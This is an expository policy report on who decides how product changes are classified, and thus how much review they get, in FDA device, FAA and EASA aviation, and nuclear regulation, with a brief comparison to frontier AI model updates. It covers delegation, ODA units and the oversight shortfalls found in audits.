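# Who classifies a change: delegated and self-classification in aviation, medical devices, nuclear power and frontier AI

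## What classifying a change decides, and who can be given the decision

Many products cannot go on sale or into service until a regulator, or a body working under a regulator's rules, has approved them. The products keep changing after approval, for example because a supplier stops making a material or engineers want to fix a fault. Reviewing every change from scratch would delay trivial fixes by months, but without any reviews the original approval would mean little after a few years. Regulators therefore sort changes into classes, which determine whether a change may go ahead or has to wait. Change classification means deciding which class a change falls into. In aviation, medical devices and nuclear power, the person who decides often works for the company that wants the change, or for a firm paid by that company.

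The same decision arises for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Developers often change these models after release by training them further, connecting them to new tools, rewriting their standing instructions, or tightening or loosening their safeguards. Each change is a model update, and someone has to judge whether the earlier version's safety test results still apply to the new one.

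### One catheter, two paths

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most moderate-risk devices through a notification called a 510(k). Its guidance for manufacturers, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), includes a hypothetical case in which a company wants to make its catheter from a different polymer. The new polymer has a different chemical formulation, so the company's risk assessment identifies a new biocompatibility risk, that the patient's body might react badly to it. The next question on the FDA's flowchart is whether the company has already used the same material in a similar device that is legally on the market.

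If the company has not used the polymer before in a comparable cleared catheter, the change needs a new 510(k), and the company may not sell the altered catheter until the FDA clears it. A competitor's use of the same polymer does not count, because the competitor may formulate or finish the material differently. The company does not need a new 510(k) if it has used the polymer, with the same formulation and processing, in another cleared catheter with the same kind and duration of contact and the same performance specifications. It records its reasoning in a document the industry calls a letter to file, and can then sell the altered catheter. The FDA sees the document only if one of its investigators asks for it.

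The same physical change can take either path, depending on the company's past experience with the polymer, and the company itself judges whether that experience is similar enough to count.

The baseline for classifying a change is the catheter as the FDA last cleared it, which may be several versions behind the one in production. If the company compared each version only with its predecessor, a series of changes that each looked harmless could add up to a very different device from the one the FDA cleared. The FDA therefore tells manufacturers to compare each new version with the cleared device, and to submit a new 510(k) once the cumulative effect crosses the threshold. US aviation rules contain a similar safeguard. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges whether a change to an aircraft is significant, it considers the change "in context with all previous relevant design changes"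 (*Changes to Type Certificates*, in the eCFR, the US government's online version of federal regulations).

The threshold is the line between one class and the next. A change to a 510(k) device crosses it if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or if the intended use changes in a major way. For aircraft, US and European rules separate minor from major changes in nearly identical words. A minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or other characteristics that bear on airworthiness, and every other change is major. None of these phrases includes a number, and the FDA concedes that its staff and manufacturers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently. Its examples suggest that a single number would help little in classifying changes. A bile-duct stent 2 mm wider than any the maker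 has had cleared needs a new 510(k), because the extra width raises the risk of rupturing the duct, but a urinary catheter several millimetres longer than any cleared version generally does not.

The word "significant" also has different meanings in different regimes. In the US device rule, a significant change is one that requires a new submission. In US aviation, it is one that must generally meet the current airworthiness standards instead of older ones. A change in US aviation can be major without being significant.

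### Two ways to get it wrong

Under-classification puts a change in a lower class than the rules require, so any risk it carries reaches patients or passengers without review. *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information*, a draft FAA policy, addresses one form of it. The policy would bar manufacturers from approving as minor any airliner change that would materially alter safety-critical information, such as the failure modes of a system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command.

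Over-classification sends a harmless change to review, which delays the company and occupies reviewers who could be looking at something riskier. Delay can also reduce safety. The FDA's threshold counts improvements as well as harms, so a company needs a new 510(k) if it thickens the wire in its stents to make them fracture less often, and doctors must use the old stent while they wait. That submission is correctly classified, but every unnecessary one does the same sort of harm.

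Regulators can also notice over-classification more easily than under-classification. If a company over-classifies a change, a reviewer receives the submission and may see that it was unnecessary. If the company under-classifies the change, it sends the regulator nothing, and the main trace of the error is in the company's own files, provided the company recorded its reasoning. A regulator therefore cannot tell from the submissions it receives how often companies under-classify changes.

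### Classifying, approving and certifying

People often confuse classifying a change with two later decisions. Approving a change means finding that the altered design meets the rules, and certifying a finished product means finding that a particular unit matches the approved design. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a report for the US Congress, explains that in aviation a type certificate covers a design, an amended type certificate covers a modified design, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate after final assembly.

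A recent decision about Boeing shows how the three get mixed up. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could again issue the airworthiness certificates for all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, after a trial period in which the company and the agency had issued them in alternate weeks. The Associated Press headlined its report *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). But the decision concerned individual aircraft at the end of the production line and, as Airways pointed out, did not mean that Boeing was certifying the type designs. It also did not settle who decides whether an alteration to the 737 MAX is minor or major. An inspector who compares a new aircraft with its approved design may well catch a missing fastener, but the comparison will not reveal that a design change was put in the wrong class if the change has become part of the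 approved design, because the aircraft will match it.

Some rules do combine two of the decisions. Under European aviation law, a single body both classifies and approves minor changes, according to *21.A.90A Scope*, a compilation of rules and guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). On the catheter's second path, once the company has decided that a record is enough, no approval follows and nobody outside the company has to decide anything.

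### Four arrangements

Regulators have four main ways of assigning the decision.

| Who decides | Who signs, and in whose name | Who pays the decider | What the regulator sees, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator | An official, for the regulator | The public, or the company through official fees | The case for the change, before it goes ahead |
| A delegate of the regulator | Often a company employee, for the regulator | The company | The parts it keeps for itself beforehand, much of the rest afterwards |
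| A third party | An outside assessor, for the assessing body | The company, by contract | The body's competence beforehand, samples of its work later |
| The company | A company employee, for the company | The company | The company's records, if it asks for them |

Companies may still pay the regulator when it makes the decision. EASA must charge fees for the certificates and approvals it issues. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in GAO (1992) that several European authorities already charged manufacturers for certification work, while the FAA did not. But these fees give a company little influence over the official, who earns the same salary whatever the decision.

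Under delegation, a private person signs with the state's authority. The FAA authorises private individuals, called designees, to make specified findings, and it also delegates to whole companies through organization designation authorization (ODA). Elias quotes the FAA's view that designees performing a delegated function are "legally distinct from and act independent of the organizations that employ them", though those organisations still pay them. The FAA can withdraw a delegation at any time and reverse a delegate's decisions, but it may see the work only after it is done. According to the FAA, when a company's ODA unit issues a standard airworthiness certificate, the unit inspects the aircraft, documents the results and issues the certificate before sending the package to the agency. The agency also insists that it has "never allowed companies to police themselves or self-certify their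 aircraft". The Associated Press headline was right that the company employs the person signing, but that person does use the FAA's authority, as the agency says.

A third party paid by the company can make the decision instead of the company. In EU device law this is the role of the notified body, an organisation that a member state designates to assess devices and that the manufacturer chooses. Its assessors have no stake in the product, but they do have some stake in keeping the manufacturer as a client.

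In the fourth arrangement, self-classification, the company decides in its own name and a regulator may inspect the result later. The catheter maker works this way. European aircraft manufacturers come close to it for minor changes. A design organisation that EASA has approved can classify and approve these changes itself, keeping the supporting data on record in case EASA asks. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) describes such companies as taking certain decisions "instead of the Agency", which is different from acting on the agency's behalf. Unlike with the catheter maker, EASA examines the organisation before letting it make these decisions. Frontier AI developers also start from self-classification, since their own staff make the first judgement about an update, but there is not always an inspector entitled to ask for the file.

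Who is legally responsible for compliance findings does not reliably show how closely a regulator reviews a manufacturer's work. The FAA delegates most of its findings on whether a new airliner design complies with the rules to manufacturers, who make them on its behalf. EASA officials told GAO that European manufacturers are "themselves responsible for making all compliance findings", under EASA's oversight, according to Aviation Today's *New Report Compares EASA, FAA Approaches to Certifying New Commercial Airplanes* (2022). GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (2022) found that both regulators rely on manufacturers, and that EASA reviews some elements of their work that the FAA does not, even though the European arrangement sounds more permissive.

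One company can also work under several arrangements at once. According to the FAA draft policy, a US airliner manufacturer must itself determine whether a design change is minor or major. It may be able to approve a minor change before the FAA receives any data. The FAA determines whether the change is significant. The company's ODA unit may then certify the finished aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

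### Why regulators give the decision away

The FAA delegates in large part because it has too few staff to do the work itself. In 2021 its certification service had about 1,350 employees to oversee about 1,600 manufacturers, and the Seattle office that dealt mainly with Boeing's airliners had about 40, according to Elias. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a congressional hearing in March 2019 that without ODA the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion (reported by the aviation news service AIN, 2019). He was answering critics of the programme, and his figure presumably assumes that federal staff would take over nearly everything that delegates do. Even if the agency needed only half that many extra employees, the certification service would have had to grow to several times its size.

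Delegates already perform most of the FAA's certification activities. Claims Journal (2019) cited a GAO figure of more than 90 percent. Older testimony on the US Department of Transportation's website put the share at about 94 percent, but only for analysis and testing, one of four stages in a certification project. The other stages include setting the rules that a design must meet and making the final decision. The share of activities delegated is therefore weak evidence of who made the most important judgements.

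The second reason to delegate is expertise. A manufacturer's engineers know the product better than a visiting official can, and the FAA argues that delegation multiplies the technical expertise available to it. The FAA also says that delegating routine tasks frees its own staff to work on new technology and the issues most critical to safety. US aviation authorities have delegated work to private individuals since the 1920s.

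Regulators also delegate for speed. A 2019 European Commission regulation widened the privileges of approved design organisations, partly "to reduce administrative burden", and let them certify certain major changes themselves. The changes must be of limited novelty, and the organisation must have performed well on similar ones with EASA involved. The FAA's latest extension of ODA, which since October 2025 can cover the testing of pilots, has a similar purpose, which the FAA's *General ACODA Briefing* describes as to "increase capacity to manage growing workload".

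The same facts create a conflict of interest, because the people who know a product best mostly work for the company that wants to ship it. Over-classifying a change delays the company immediately, whereas much of the harm from under-classifying it falls later and on other people. Companies also have reasons not to under-classify. Selling an altered device without the clearance it needed is illegal, and one bad accident can cost far more than a review. But the strength of the legal deterrent depends on how likely someone is to check the file. Managers also don't have to order a particular answer, since an engineer who knows the delivery schedule can work out which one would be welcome. In 2020, Congress responded to this risk by making it unlawful for companies to put undue pressure on the members of their ODA units.

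People disagree about how much to delegate. Michael Perrone, president of the union that represents FAA inspectors, said of the 90 percent share that "it should be nowhere near that", Claims Journal reported. His members would presumably do some of the work if less of it were delegated. A committee of outside experts that reviewed the delegation system after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed argued against any step that would "systematically dismantle" it, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. An agency that delegates because it is short of people will also be short of people to check its delegates. According to Elias, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2015 that the FAA had no comprehensive process for working out how many staff it needed to oversee ODA companies.

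## Classifying an aircraft design change as minor, major or significant

A company that wants to alter a certified aircraft must first decide whether the change is minor or major, because that determines how much the FAA sees before the change goes ahead. If the change is major, the company must also settle whether the altered parts have to meet today's safety standards or only the older ones listed in the aircraft's type certificate. For a decades-old design, the difference between the two can be large enough to stop a project.

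### Minor or major

Under section 21.93 of the US regulations, as given in the eCFR, a design change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or any other characteristic that affects its airworthiness. An appreciable effect on any one of these makes the change major. A new cabin reading lamp with the same weight and power draw would ordinarily be minor. A battery with a different chemistry might match the old one in weight and output and still be major, because it could catch fire in a new way. An engineer therefore cannot classify a change as minor just by checking the five named characteristics.

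Section 21.95 allows approval of a minor change "under a method acceptable to the FAA" before the agency receives any supporting data. For a major change, section 21.97 requires the applicant to submit the data to the FAA, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules, explain how it showed compliance, and certify that it has complied. Company employees acting for the FAA may make many of the compliance findings.

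In 2009 the FAA drafted guidance on distinguishing minor from major design changes. The draft set out a way of assessing how a change affects system safety (ASA 2009, a copy marked up by the Aviation Suppliers Association). According to AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010), the Modification and Replacement Parts Association (MARPA) complained that the draft seemed to add uncertainty. In *New Proposed Standards for Distinguishing Major/Minor Changes in Type Design* (2009), MARPA also argued that section 21.93 does not require a company to identify a change as minor or major. MARPA had an interest in lighter paperwork, but its reading of the text is fair, since the section defines the classes without saying who must classify changes. The FAA takes the opposite view in its more recent draft policy on safety-critical information, which makes the manufacturer responsible for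 the classification.

### Old standards or new

Regulators revise airworthiness standards continually, and the editions that an aircraft had to meet are its certification basis. An older text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of applicable regulations* shows that, before 2000, a company changing an aircraft could generally choose between the standards in the type certificate and those in force when it applied. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) changed this in response to a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes. Under section 21.101, known as the changed product rule, a change must now meet the standards in force on the date of application unless an exception applies. An application to change an airliner lasts five years. If the project overruns, the company has to choose a later application date,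 which can bring in newer standards.

The duty covers the change and the areas it affects. The 2000 rule referred to the "changed product", which could be read to mean the whole aircraft. The FAA replaced the phrase in 2012 and explained in its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) that it had never meant companies to recertify everything. An affected area can still extend well beyond the altered part. If a company adds a fuel tank, the existing tanks may count as affected because the aircraft transfers and measures its fuel differently.

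If the FAA finds that a change is not significant, the company can keep older standards, though none older than those in the type certificate. If the change is significant, the company can still keep older standards for areas the change does not affect, and for affected areas where meeting the newer standard would not contribute materially to safety or would be impractical.

A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not retain its general configuration or its principles of construction, or if the assumptions used to certify it no longer hold. The main guidance on applying these criteria is the FAA's advisory circular *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016). Lengthening the fuselage changes the general configuration. Replacing metal with composite in the primary structure changes the principles of construction. Pressurising a cabin that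 was certified as unpressurised invalidates the certification assumptions. The FAA applies all three criteria to the whole aircraft, so a new way of making one component is not significant.

The applicant proposes whether to classify a change as significant, and the FAA makes the final decision. The FAA doesn't make this decision for minor changes, which it automatically treats as not significant. A company that wrongly classifies a change as minor therefore also avoids the question of whether the change must meet newer standards.

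A company needs a new type certificate if a change is so extensive that it requires "a substantially complete investigation of compliance" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes requiring a new type certificate*). The FAA calls such changes substantial, and the whole aircraft must then meet current standards, including the unaltered parts. Examples for airliners include going from four engines to two, moving the wing from the top of the fuselage to the bottom, and replacing an all-metal airframe with an all-composite one.

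### Where the line falls

The FAA's circular contains long tables of examples, which the Brazilian, Canadian and European authorities have also adopted. The following pairs come from the tables for airliners.

| Not significant | Significant |
|---|---|
| Carbon brakes in place of steel ones | Electrically actuated brakes in place of hydraulic ones |
| A touchscreen as a new way for pilots to enter commands (typically) | Voice control as a new way for pilots to enter commands (probably) |
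| A new cabin interior in a fuselage of the same length | A longer or shorter cabin |
| Deactivating exits and carrying fewer passengers | Raising the maximum number of passengers |
| A different engine in the same position with less than 10 percent more thrust | An increase in thrust of more than 10 percent |

A change in the left-hand column can still be major. Carbon brakes, for example, need recertification, but the company can use the existing certification basis.

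Replacing an airliner's engines with more efficient ones can fall close to the line between a significant change and one that is not significant. If the new engine sits in the same position and produces 6 percent more thrust, the extra thrust alone does not make the change significant. But newer engines often save fuel by sending a larger share of their air around the core, which requires a larger fan and a wider housing, or nacelle. The FAA classifies a wider nacelle of this kind as significant because it affects how the whole aircraft performs and handles, but it makes an exception for a "small increase" in diameter, without giving a figure. Moving the engine to make room for the wider nacelle could also make the change significant. Competent engineers could disagree about how to classify the same design, and the applicant's engineers classify it first.

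### Using the exceptions

A change can be classified as significant without every affected part having to meet the latest standard. In one of the FAA's examples, a company adds winglets, the upturned wingtips that reduce drag, which requires a few new fasteners in the wing fuel tanks. The latest standard requires structural protection against lightning. The company uses fasteners with sealed caps, which exceed the old standard but do not meet the latest one. If the company can show that full compliance would not materially improve safety, it can keep the old standard for the fasteners, but it must include the sealed caps in the design.

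The impracticality exception requires weighing cost against safety. A company can count the cost of redesigning the product and demonstrating compliance, but not the cost of changing drawings and compliance documents. It also cannot argue that it is too small to afford the work. The FAA admits that clear criteria are difficult to specify, and says companies find the exception easier to justify when they and the agency agree early that the effort would be out of proportion. Early agreement saves work, but it means the company and the agency can form one of the most discretionary judgements in the process in conversation.

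The FAA can also require a change that is not significant to meet newer standards if the old ones are inadequate for it. For example, some airliners were certified under standards that did not cover lightning or intense radio fields. A company that installs a flight-critical electronic display in one of them must meet the later rules on both hazards.

### Splitting a project into smaller changes

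A company can alter the classification by dividing up a project. Redesigning the cabin floor is not significant by itself, but it is significant as part of converting a passenger aircraft into a freighter. The FAA therefore tells applicants to group related changes, meaning those that depend on one another or where one is a prerequisite for another. For example, to carry more passengers, a manufacturer may have to lengthen the fuselage, and the added weight may require more thrust. The FAA judges those changes together. If the manufacturer modernises the flight deck at the same time, the FAA may judge that separately, because carrying more passengers does not require it.

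Companies can also spread changes over time. In the FAA's example, an applicant wants to increase an aircraft's weight by 5 percent after earlier increases of 3 and 4 percent. The applicant has to count all three, which add up to about 12 percent. That exceeds the 10 percent threshold for a significant increase in an airliner's design weight, although none of the three would on its own. A company that plans a series of changes from the start should declare them all in its first application. The FAA will reconsider its classification if it later finds that an application belongs to a series.

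The count covers only changes made since the company last brought the relevant standards up to date. The FAA illustrates this with an imaginary family of airliners, the X-100, X-200 and X-300. Both later models kept the X-100's edition of the standard on how well the structure tolerates damage. A company that wants to change the X-300 in a way that involves this standard must consider the cumulative effect of the two earlier redesigns and whether a newer edition should apply.

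These safeguards work best for quantities that add up. The FAA's examples of accumulating changes are thrust, weight and fuselage length, and a reviewer can total any of them from the records. A reviewer can't total a new warning, a rearranged display and a revision to the control software in the same way, although together they could affect a pilot more than any one of them would alone. The circular also applies only to major changes, and section 21.93 contains no cumulative test, so a long run of minor changes might never prompt a review of their combined effect.

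The choice of baseline can affect the classification as much as the arithmetic does. Some airliners are certified without a cabin interior, under standards that do not require crash-tested seats. In another of the FAA's examples, a company installs an interior with crash-tested seats, and the aircraft later goes to an operator that does not need them. The company fitting the next interior can use the bare aircraft as its baseline, so it does not have to install crash-tested seats.

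### The European rules

Point 21.A.91 of the EU's aviation rules separates minor from major changes by a similar test, but it also covers noise, emissions and the operational suitability data used in areas such as pilot training. The FAA handles noise separately, classifying a change that may make an airliner louder as an "acoustical change" whether it is otherwise minor or major. The same change can therefore be minor in the United States and major in Europe.

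Point 21.A.101 closely follows the US rule on the choice of standards, with the same criteria for significance and the same exceptions, because the authorities developed the two rules together. But two authorities can still classify a change differently. When a manufacturer sells an aircraft abroad, the foreign authority has to validate the home authority's approval. The foreign authority may want to reclassify a change as significant if its own standards are different, according to the Changed Product Rule ARC's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026). The ARC, a committee of industry members that advises the FAA, warns that such disagreements delay approvals and can leave manufacturers building different configurations for different markets. In June, Shepardson (2026) reported in *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications* that the FAA plans to mirror some of EASA's requirements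 for new commercial aircraft. If the FAA adopts the plan, there may be fewer such disagreements.

### Should old designs keep old standards?

Letting an existing design keep the standards it first met is often called grandfathering. The best argument for it is that years of safe flight are also evidence of safety. The FAA tells applicants that "it makes little sense to mandate changes to well understood designs" if their service record is acceptable and the new standard does not address a fault in that design. Redesigning one part can also make the company design and build a new model differently from the rest of its family.

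The ARC adds that strict classification can discourage safety improvements. If one improvement makes a change significant, the company must apply the latest version of every relevant standard throughout the affected area, and may leave the old equipment in place instead. The strength of this argument depends on how often companies would really abandon an improvement, and they have an obvious reason to say they would.

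One argument against grandfathering is that a good service record is weaker evidence of an aircraft's safety once old and new systems interact. The *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) acknowledges that manufacturers have extensively integrated systems that used to be independent. Its 2026 addendum gives the example of a software change that adds one cockpit alert. Engineers have to assess the alert together with the rest of the cockpit, because in an emergency it could overload a crew that is already handling other warnings. Grandfathering also favours companies with an old design over competitors that must certify a new one to current standards. The case against grandfathering became more pressing after two crashes of the 737 MAX, a derivative of an airliner first certified in 1967.

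Companies also seem to have used the exception for changes that are not significant more broadly than the FAA intended. Before 2000, the rule explicitly required newer standards where the old ones were inadequate for a redesigned component or system. The FAA dropped that wording because it expected newer standards to apply by default. According to the Changed Product Rule ARC, people have since understood the rule to let any change that is not significant go back to the old standards. The ARC is a committee of manufacturers and modifiers, so this admission is awkward for its members and therefore more credible.

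### Attempts at reform since 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to form an international team to address concerns about the changed product rule. The agency published the team's proposals two years later with its *Notice of Availability of Recommendations*. The FAA set up an aviation rulemaking committee (ARC) in April 2024 and aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. The ARC delivered 14 recommendations in December 2024 and 28 more in July 2026. As of August 2026, the criteria for a significant change were still the same. The most recent amendment to section 21.101, in February 2024, came with new fuel-efficiency rules, and the ARC's latest proposals are still revisions to the 2016 circular.

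The international team and the ARC disagree about whether a new safety standard can itself make a change significant. Under section 21.101, the FAA considers "all related revisions to the applicable regulations", but the circular does not allow a change to be classified as significant because a later standard is important. The international team argues that if an aircraft gets new avionics, for example, and regulators have rewritten the standard for alerting pilots since the aircraft was certified, the original assumptions may no longer be valid. The ARC wants to remove later standards from the test. It argues that authorities have never classified a change as significant because of a later standard alone, and that they have no consistent way to measure how important a new standard is.

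The argument from past practice is weak, because past practice is what Congress asked the FAA to re-examine. The ARC's alternative is more persuasive. It would write into the rule that a company cannot use an older standard if the FAA finds it inadequate. The new alerting standard could then apply to the new avionics under either proposal, but the proposals differ on the other standards for the affected area. If the change is significant, the latest version of each standard applies unless the company justifies an exception. Under the ARC's wording, the older versions stay unless someone shows that they are inadequate, and much of that work would fall to the FAA, which is already short of staff.

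The two groups have also argued over definitions. The ARC reports a perception that regulators use "assumptions used for certification" as a "wild card" to make changes significant. The international team worried that the ARC's first definition of a "product level change" could lead to fewer significant changes, and the ARC simplified it. The ARC would also raise the threshold for a substantial change, which requires a new type certificate. A change would be substantial if the company had to re-establish "nearly all" of the evidence of compliance, rather than if "most" of the existing evidence no longer applied, as the circular has it.

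Another proposal would give each type certificate at least one reference type design. The FAA would compare later changes with this fixed configuration to judge whether together they amount to a substantial change. A company could establish a newer reference only by showing that the whole aircraft meets a single edition of the standards. That would stop the baseline from moving forward with each derivative while the aircraft is still held to some older standards. The ARC does not generally favour the idea, but has offered what it calls a compromise version.

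The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 directed the agency to propose a rule requiring public notice and comment before it grants an impracticality exception. The requirement does not cover exceptions granted because a newer standard would add little to safety. A company that wanted to avoid public comment would therefore have a reason to argue that the safety benefit is small rather than that the cost is too high.

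## Acting for the FAA: individual designees and authorised companies

In the United States, the person who finds on the FAA's behalf that a major change meets the rules is often an engineer employed by the manufacturer.

The legal basis for delegation is section 44702(d) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Issuance of certificates*. It allows the head of the FAA to delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, and the issuing of the certificate, to "a qualified private person" or to an employee whom that person supervises. The FAA can withdraw delegations and overrule delegates, and it must reverse any delegate's action it finds unreasonable or unwarranted. Part 183 of the federal aviation regulations contains the detailed rules, with separate subparts for individuals and organisations.

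### From appointed individuals to authorised companies

The FAA's predecessor set up its main designee programmes in the 1940s, covering engineers, manufacturing inspectors and pilot examiners. From the 1950s the government also delegated work to companies, starting with makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It then added repair stations and airlines that modified aircraft, and later companies that carried out major repairs. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) replaced four programmes with the ODA and opened delegation to companies that held no FAA certificate.

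Fourteen of the 36 commenters opposed the proposal, including United Airlines and two unions representing FAA staff. One commenter warned that the FAA would check companies' systems instead of their engineering, and that safety would suffer over time. The FAA replied that managing an organisation was more efficient than managing its employees one by one, and would free FAA staff for tasks more critical to safety.

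The 2005 rule also changed who chooses the person making the finding. The FAA appoints an individual designee and decides whether to renew the appointment. Members of an ODA unit, by contrast, "are not considered appointed by the FAA". The company selects, trains and periodically assesses them. At first, a company had to send the FAA the names of proposed members, and the agency could object. The FAA expected to relax this check once a company had shown that it could choose qualified people. Boeing, Piper and the Aerospace Industries Association complained that this review of individuals contradicted the idea of overseeing a system.

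The FAA expected many designees at large companies to give up their individual status and join an ODA unit. An engineer who did so might keep doing the same work for the same salary, but their authority would now depend on their place in the unit, which the employer could take away.

Congress partly reversed this in 2020. The U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members* requires FAA approval of unit members whom aircraft and engine designers have selected since January 2022. In 2024 the FAA drafted procedures to implement this, under which companies with a type certification ODA still choose the candidates, and the FAA approves them and assigns them FAA advisers.

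### How an ODA works

A company applies by describing the functions it wants, its qualifications and where the proposed unit would sit in its organisation. Under the eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization*, it needs enough staff and facilities, and experience with both the work and FAA procedures. The FAA must also see a need for the delegation, so it can turn down a qualified applicant.

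The application includes a draft procedures manual, which the FAA must approve before it grants the ODA. The manual lists the only functions the unit may perform, with their limits, and sets out how the unit will perform them, how the company will appoint and train members, and how it will audit the unit. The manual also specifies which of its provisions the company may change without asking the FAA, so the FAA has to classify changes to the manual as well as changes to the aircraft.

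A unit needs at least one administrator and the specialists to do the work. If the company moves facilities, reorganises or loses staff in a way that could affect the unit's ability to perform a function, members must stop performing it until the FAA approves the new arrangement.

For many projects, the company first sends the FAA a program notification letter, and the agency decides whether to take part. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2018), an order that applied until October 2025, describes how the agency reduced this step. In 2014 the FAA stopped requiring a letter for some projects to modify existing aircraft, and dropped the 30-day deadline for its staff to answer letters. In 2016 it exempted more projects, including some for replacement parts. The exemptions save time on routine work, but if a company wrongly decides its project is exempt, it sends no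 letter and the FAA may not learn of the project until later.

A unit member then examines the drawings, analyses and test results, and determines whether the change complies. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Ethics Training for Unit Members* (2026) requires members to use the same care and judgement the FAA would. The company must give them enough authority to do the job and protect them from conflicting duties and interference. Since 2016 the FAA has also allowed some design approvals to rest on the applicant's own showing of compliance, without requiring a specific approval by a unit member or a separate finding by anyone acting for the FAA.

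The company keeps the data behind each design approval and the record of the unit member's decision for as long as the ODA lasts, and its audits of the unit for five years. The eCFR text applies these duties to approvals and certificates. It does not separately list a record of the decision that a change was minor, although a manual can require one.

The FAA may inspect the company's facilities, products and records at any time. If it suspends or terminates an ODA, the company, unlike the holder of an ordinary FAA certificate, cannot appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board. In practice, suspending a large manufacturer's ODA would disrupt both the company and the FAA, because the work would return to the FAA, which lacks the staff to do it. On 18 July 2025 there were 74 active ODA holders and one suspended, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Webinar*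 (2025).

### What an ODA holder may decide

The FAA's order sets out the functions available for each type of ODA, and each company's manual narrows them. According to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*, companies are typically authorised to do what they would otherwise ask the FAA to do for them. The table covers the main decisions about changes. Its entry on replacement parts follows the 2005 rule, and its entry on airworthiness directives follows the order that the FAA replaced in 2025.

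| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a design change is minor or major | The manufacturer, as applicant |
| Whether a major change is significant | The FAA, after the applicant proposes an answer |
| Approving a manufacturer's design changes to its own products | Its ODA unit, if authorised |
| Issuing a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing design | An ODA unit, if authorised |
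| Approving the data for major repairs and alterations | An ODA unit, if authorised |
| Allowing an alternative way to comply with an airworthiness directive, an order to correct an unsafe condition | An ODA unit, for limited cases |
| Approving a company to make replacement parts | The FAA for the original approval; an ODA unit can issue supplements |

The first row matters most for under-classification. The rules on authority and interference protect unit members when they perform delegated functions. An engineer who classifies a change as minor acts for the manufacturer, and has that protection only if the company's procedures bring the unit into the decision.

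The FAA also reserves some findings for itself, and no unit member may issue an approval until the agency has made them. Since 2020 the U.S. Code has restricted delegation for any airliner feature whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The FAA may not delegate findings of compliance on such a feature, or the review of its safety assessment, until it has validated the assumptions about human factors, such as how quickly pilots will react to a fault. The restriction does not apply if the FAA decides that the task is routine. The statute does not define "routine", so this protection also depends on how the FAA classifies the work.

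### The European alternative

A European manufacturer with design organisation approval holds comparable authority in its own right. Its listed privileges include classifying changes as minor or major under procedures that EASA has agreed, so EASA's approval and later audits cover that authority. In the United States, classification comes before the delegated work and is not always part of it.

EASA sets its involvement in major changes according to risk. Under the European Commission's 2019 regulation, the applicant divides the work of demonstrating compliance into groups. For each group, it estimates how likely an unnoticed failure to comply is and how much that would affect safety, then proposes how much EASA should check. EASA decides, considering how novel, complex and critical the design is and how well the company has performed before. This focuses EASA on the new features in each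 project. But a major change that the company has wrongly classified as minor never goes through this assessment.

The United States nearly adopted something similar. In 2003 Congress provided for design organisation certificates. The FAA explained in 2005 that these would give companies privileges like those of delegated organisations, but with the authority of a certificate. They remain on the statutory list of certificates the FAA may issue, but the agency based the ODA on delegation, which it can withdraw more easily than a certificate.

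### Where the FAA's attention went

The FAA defends delegation partly by arguing that it frees staff for new and safety-critical work. *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, is a good test of that claim. The office, which audits the department, examined six ODA companies and the FAA teams that oversaw them. It chose five at random and added an engine maker.

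The FAA then had about 700 engineers and 250 inspectors in its certification offices, and about 80 of the manufacturers they oversaw had ODAs. Only Boeing had an FAA office dedicated to it. The agency's staffing model did not yet include that office, the largest of its kind, and treated all other ODA companies alike regardless of size. Team leaders at four of the six offices told the auditors they were worried about staffing and a backlog of projects.

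FAA teams had to complete a checklist every year and an audit every two years. Their audits of five of the companies in fiscal years 2013 and 2014 produced 123 findings, roughly half of them minor paperwork errors. In one case, a company used its marketing name instead of its official name on a technical document. In another, someone left informal notes in a project folder, which took the company and the FAA more than a year to resolve.

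Meanwhile, the teams left large parts of the delegated work unexamined. One inspector, responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff who acted for the FAA, reviewed the work of nine in a year. The auditors' statistician thought almost 60 would have been a suitable sample. The companies also had 411 people performing FAA work at their suppliers, 101 of them abroad. The FAA reviewed 16, all in the United States. Two companies accounted for 375 of the 411, so these figures mainly reflect the FAA's oversight of those two.

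The auditors also found that 70 of the 159 FAA engineers and inspectors on the six teams had not completed the minimum number of inspections in fiscal year 2014. This was partly because headquarters expected at least one inspection from each person, while some teams thought one for each technical specialty was enough. This confusion makes the figure weaker evidence of neglect, but it also means that experienced staff did not know what the agency required.

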